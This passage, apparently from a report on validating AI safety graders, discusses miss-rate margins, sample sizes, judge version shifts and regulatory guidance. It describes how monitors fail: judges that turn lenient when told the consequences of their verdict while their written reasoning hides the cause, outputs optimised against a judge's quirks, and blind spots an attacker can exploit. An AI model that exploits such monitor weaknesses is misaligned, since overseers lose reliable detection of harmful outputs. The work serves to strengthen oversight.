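Operators also need the absolute limit in addition to non-inferiority to reviewers, much as the essay-scoring criteria combine a fixed floor with a limit on the loss. If reviewers miss 20% of harmful outputs and the margin is 5 points, a grader that misses almost 25% can pass. The comparison with reviewers still matters when they are very good, because replacing people who miss 1% with a grader that misses 4% would quadruple the number of harmful outputs missed, even though the grader meets a 5% limit.

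### How many unsafe cases it takes

If a grader's true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent unsafe cases is $(1-m)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a limit, a grader exactly at the limit must have at most a 5% chance of doing as well as this one did. With no misses, that requires

$$(1-m_{max})^n \le 0.05$$

To show with 95% confidence that an automated judge's miss rate is below a limit of 5%, evaluators need 59 test cases with no misses. Dividing 3 by the limit gives roughly the number of cases needed, and each miss raises that number.

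| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The smallest number of cases is rarely the best choice. A grader with a true miss rate of 1%, well inside the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of catching all of 59 cases. With 124 cases and two misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 87%. The team has to choose the number of cases and the allowed misses before the test. If it starts with 59 cases, finds one miss, then adds 34 cases and passes the grader if it misses none of them, a grader exactly at the limit passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

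Comparing the grader with human reviewers takes more cases. Suppose both judge the same confirmed unsafe cases, they disagree on 10% of them, and the margin is 5 points. At the one-sided 2.5% level that European regulators use for clinical trials, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.05^2} \approx 314$$

unsafe cases, assuming that the grader and the reviewers are equally good. If the grader is really 2 points worse, the number rises to about 870.

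The protocol must also define what counts as a miss and which total to divide the misses by. Said and Sani's judge would meet a 10% limit on their reported figure but exceed it if its misses were divided by the number of unsafe responses. Some graders also return output that isn't a verdict. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark that tests both chatbots and safety judges, the grader NeMoGuard did this 625 times on about 35,500 responses. The benchmark excludes these outputs when it compares error rates across categories. In a live system that lets a response through unless the grader flags it, the protocol must count each of these outputs as a miss when the response is unsafe.

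### Where the unsafe cases come from

If 1% of outputs are unsafe, finding 299 unsafe cases means labelling about 30,000 random outputs. In the imaginary service, only 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, so finding 299 of them would mean labelling about 3 million.

Checking a random sample of the outputs a grader passed doesn't reliably show what share of harmful outputs it missed. Suppose the grader passed a million outputs in a month, and people read 3,000 of them and found nothing harmful. The harmful share of passed outputs is then probably below 0.1%, but that still allows up to 1,000 harmful outputs. If the grader caught 76 harmful outputs that month, it could have missed more than 90% of the total.

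Teams therefore have to use enriched samples, which contain far more unsafe cases than ordinary traffic. They can collect outputs that other graders flagged or users complained about, or write harmful cases themselves. However, the cases that are easiest to find are probably also the easiest to grade. Suppose half of all harmful outputs are blatant and half subtle, and the grader misses 2% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Its true miss rate is 16%, but if the search finds 90% of the blatant cases and only 20% of the subtle ones, the miss rate in the enriched sample will be about 7%.

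Adding more cases from the same search won't remove this error. A team can reduce it by searching in several unrelated ways, reporting the miss rate for each source of cases, and spending part of the budget on random outputs. It can also set a stricter margin. The European Medicines Agency asks for this when a company knows in advance that its trial will differ from earlier trials in ways that could affect the result. The same reasoning applies to a validation sample that differs from live traffic.

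### Separate margins, and a pass in every domain

Two graders with similar agreement rates show why misses and false alarms need separate limits. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used the first, which agreed with people most often among the four judges it compared. The second comes from *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that process audio. The last two rows apply each grader's error rates to the imaginary service. The real rates would differ, since neither sample resembles ordinary traffic.

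| | *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | *SARSteer* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Misses | 13 of 112 (11.6%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| False alarms | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 43 of 314 (13.7%) |
| Harmful outputs let through each month | About 12 | About 2 |
| Safe outputs flagged each month | About 11,000 | About 137,000 |

Three misses in 186 cases are few enough to show a miss rate below 5%, so the *SARSteer* grader would meet the service's limit on misses. But its false alarm rate would be 27 times the limit, because it flags harmless responses that merely mention a dangerous topic. A single limit on agreement can't usefully distinguish these graders, and neither could serve as the sole filter.

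Limits on false alarms are easy to test, since nearly every randomly sampled output is safe. If the grader flags none of 598 safe outputs, its false-alarm rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence.

The grader should also have to pass in each domain of harm separately, because a pooled sample can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 280 of 300 unsafe cases concern fraud and 20 concern biological weapons, and the grader catches every fraud case but misses 6 of the biological weapons cases. Its overall miss rate is 2%, which meets a 5% limit, but its miss rate for biological weapons is 30%. The limits should also be stricter for more dangerous domains, since missing a weapon recipe does more damage than missing an insult.

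Requiring a pass in every domain needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that TOST needs none, but it does make good graders more likely to fail. With five domains, 59 cases in each, and no misses allowed, a grader that misses 1% everywhere would pass all five tests about 5% of the time. With 181 confirmed unsafe cases in each domain, or 905 in total, and four misses allowed in each, it would pass all five about 83% of the time.

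Most current validation samples are much too small for this. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) had people label 200 responses, but its benchmark has many categories of risk, and the paper acknowledges that most of them contain too few labeled responses for a reliable estimate. A second automated grader doesn't replace the missing human labels, and the paper treats agreement between its two graders as supporting evidence rather than human validation.

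### The case against strict margins

Cost is a fair objection to these tests. Expert time is scarce, particularly for weapons, and small developers can't assemble 905 confirmed cases. But if two experts spent 20 minutes each on every case, labelling would take about 600 hours, while the grader replaces 33,000 hours of human review a month. Finding or writing the cases would take additional time. Developers could share the cost of a common, secret set of cases, and not every system needs strict tests. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, recommends a similar tiered approach for judging the risks of general-purpose models, in which only some models undergo the costlier safety evaluations.

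A better objection is that testing against a strict limit causes delay. While a team collects cases, the service may have no review, and a grader that misses 24% of harmful outputs still stops 76 out of 100. It would be perverse to keep it switched off because it failed a test that allows only 5% to be missed. If a grader only adds to existing safeguards, the operator can switch it on as soon as its false alarms are tolerable. The operator should apply the limit on misses to later decisions, such as whether to dismiss the reviewers, release a more dangerous model, or tell the public that the filter works.

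The hardest objection to a strict limit on missed harmful outputs is that human reviewers may do no better. If reviewers miss 20% of them, rejecting any grader that misses more than 5% could keep the worse system in place. When a fair comparison shows that the grader catches more than the reviewers do, with tolerable false alarms, the operator should normally prefer the grader. But if the grader still lets through 15 harmful outputs a month and the operator had decided to accept at most 5, neither the grader nor the reviewers are good enough, and the operator has to add another safeguard or reduce the number of harmful outputs at the source.

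There is also some reason to be stricter with an automated grader than with a person, because the grader has the same blind spots in every conversation. Human reviewers' blind spots vary, and an attacker can't choose who reads the output.

### When a pass expires

A pass applies to one version of the judge, with one prompt, on one kind of input. A change to any of these can invalidate it.

Small changes to the prompt can affect a judge's verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) collected 18,240 verdicts from safety judges and found that they became more lenient when the prompt mentioned the consequences of the verdict. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 4,560 verdicts, that reasoning never acknowledged the consequences, so a person reading it would not have noticed the cause. A team should therefore test its judge with the exact prompt it will use in deployment.

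Judges can do worse on new kinds of input. *Who Judges the Judges?* compared seven safety judges with reference labels in seven categories, using basic questions and transformed versions of them. On the basic questions, the judges disagreed with the labels less than 8% of the time in 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. On the transformed questions, disagreement was higher in 45 of the 49, and for six of the judges it was between 14.2% and 23.6% in every category. Label errors may explain some of the rise, because the reference labels came partly from models and three experts audited only samples. The disagreement rates also combine misses and false alarms. Even so, good agreement on basic questions is poor evidence that a judge will agree with the labels on transformed ones.

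Training a model against the judge changes the mix of outputs the judge evaluates, so a miss rate measured before training may no longer hold. Suppose that 90 of 100 harmful outputs are blatant and the judge misses 1% of them, while the other 10 are subtle and it misses 40%. The overall miss rate is 4.9%. If training removes 95% of the blatant outputs and none of the subtle ones, the miss rate rises to 28%, although the number of missed outputs falls slightly, from 4.9 to 4.0. If training instead turns half of the blatant outputs into subtle ones and removes the rest, the judge misses 22 outputs. The operator has to measure both the number of harmful outputs and the miss rate again, using outputs from the newly trained model.

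Repeating the old test and getting the same verdicts does not revalidate a judge. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found two judges in commercial use whose verdicts were highly consistent but depended heavily on the order of the answers.

A newer judge is not necessarily a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on four datasets. Among Qwen3 models of increasing size, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain, and none of the steps between successive MiniMax releases did. Stronger judges were still biased by the order and length of answers, though less so.

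### What happens when a new version replaces the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, from October 2026, is the most detailed study of such replacements. It tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Old and new versions of three open models scored the same 348 machine-learning research proposals, whose strengths and defects human reviewers had already assessed. An audit set contained 48 of these proposals, of which 12 were sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The researchers fixed their main analyses in advance and froze the open models' weights. They later added two pairs of commercial models.

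| Replacement | Shift on the audit set (standard deviations) | Shift on the larger pool | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, interval includes zero | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 27% |
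| DeepSeek flash to pro | 0.42 more lenient | Not tested | Not tested |

New versions moved in both directions, so the belief was wrong. Some of the changes in the top 30% are noise, because a judge also changes its selection when it scores the same proposals twice. In a separate check on the three open models, replacing the version changed the selection by a further 12 to 35 percentage points.

The average shift could be misleading. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific comment on each one, and its defect counts distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones, so someone reading the comments would have seen nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored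 part of the spread in its scores. On 48 programs, the new Mistral distinguished good code from bad about as well as its predecessor, though it scored everything higher.

The researchers also tested whether the versions differed only because they had different information. Giving both the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.143 or more. Giving them facts irrelevant to the proposal narrowed the gap by at least as much.

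The paper sorts the failures into three types and proposes an audit of about 200 calls to the models before a new version goes into use.

| Failure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch together | More than half are identical, or sound and flawed items barely differ | Don't use the new version |
| The order changes | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
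| All scores move together | The versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions to accept or reject | Recalibrate |

Recalibration has limits. For Qwen and Gemma, a simple formula that converts old scores into new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

The small audit set gave too large an estimate of the shift for Gemma and far too small an estimate for the GPT models. The two GPT versions disagreed about whether to accept a proposal on 12.5% of the audit set but on 32.7% of the pool. Recalibrating on the audit set reduced the disagreement in the pool to 19.1%. The audit still correctly showed that recalibration was needed in this case, and the paper recommends a larger check when a result is close to a threshold.

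The researchers chose the thresholds by convention and formally wrote them down only after seeing much of the data. They then applied the same thresholds to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, and the diagnoses fitted. This is encouraging, but two pairs is a small sample, and switching to another company's model is usually more disruptive than upgrading. In one comparison between open models from different companies, the judges disagreed on 59% of accept-or-reject decisions.

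The study scored proposals and code, so its figures don't show how much a safety grader's miss rate changes between versions. Its 10% threshold would also be too loose for the imaginary service, whose operator can accept only 5 harmful outputs a month in all. A new version that passed an extra 10% of unsafe cases as safe would let through 10 more harmful outputs a month without triggering the threshold.

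Repeating the full test of misses and false alarms for every new version, on cases with confirmed labels, is safer than comparing the new version only with the old one. That comparison risks biocreep, where small losses accumulate from version to version. Repeating the test takes little extra work because the labels already exist, but the cases must stay secret and must not be used to tune the judge. The operator also has to know when the version changes. According to the paper, a company can alter how it runs a commercial model without changing the model's dated name.

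The paper includes a mild test of optimising against a judge. A language model revised 40 proposals over six rounds in response to the judge's comments. The scores rose, but the researchers found no sign that the revisions exploited quirks of that particular judge, and they could rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more. Training a model on a judge's verdicts applies much more pressure than six rounds of revision, so this result gives little reassurance about safety graders.

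### What official documents require

We found no law, standard or audit scheme from 2025 or 2026 that states a margin for automated evaluators. One may still exist, since several relevant documents are drafts and the rules are spread across many jurisdictions.

The closest official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, tells outside evaluators to check automated judges for bias and validate them against human judgments on a representative sample. The guidance doesn't specify how close the agreement has to be. It also doesn't cover tests of safeguards or of how models are inclined to behave, where a missed harm matters most.

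American guidance is voluntary and still being developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft practices for testing language models. A further draft, which followed in August, helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

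Singapore's voluntary guidelines, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), reject a universal baseline for applications. A medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than one that answers customers' enquiries, so each organisation must set its own threshold. This allows margins to be based on the consequences of errors, but it also lets a developer choose a convenient margin. Outsiders can challenge an operator's limits if it publishes them before testing, along with the number of harmful outputs those limits would let through.

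The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the International Network notes. The code was never likely to set numerical targets, since the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no performance indicators and stated that none should be expected in the final version.

China sets numerical thresholds for content rather than for the evaluators that check it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Developers must also reject a source of training data if a spot check finds that more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and they may use a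 classifier for the check. The protection this gives depends on the classifier's accuracy. One that missed half of the prohibited content and raised no false alarms would approve a source in which almost 10% of the content was prohibited.
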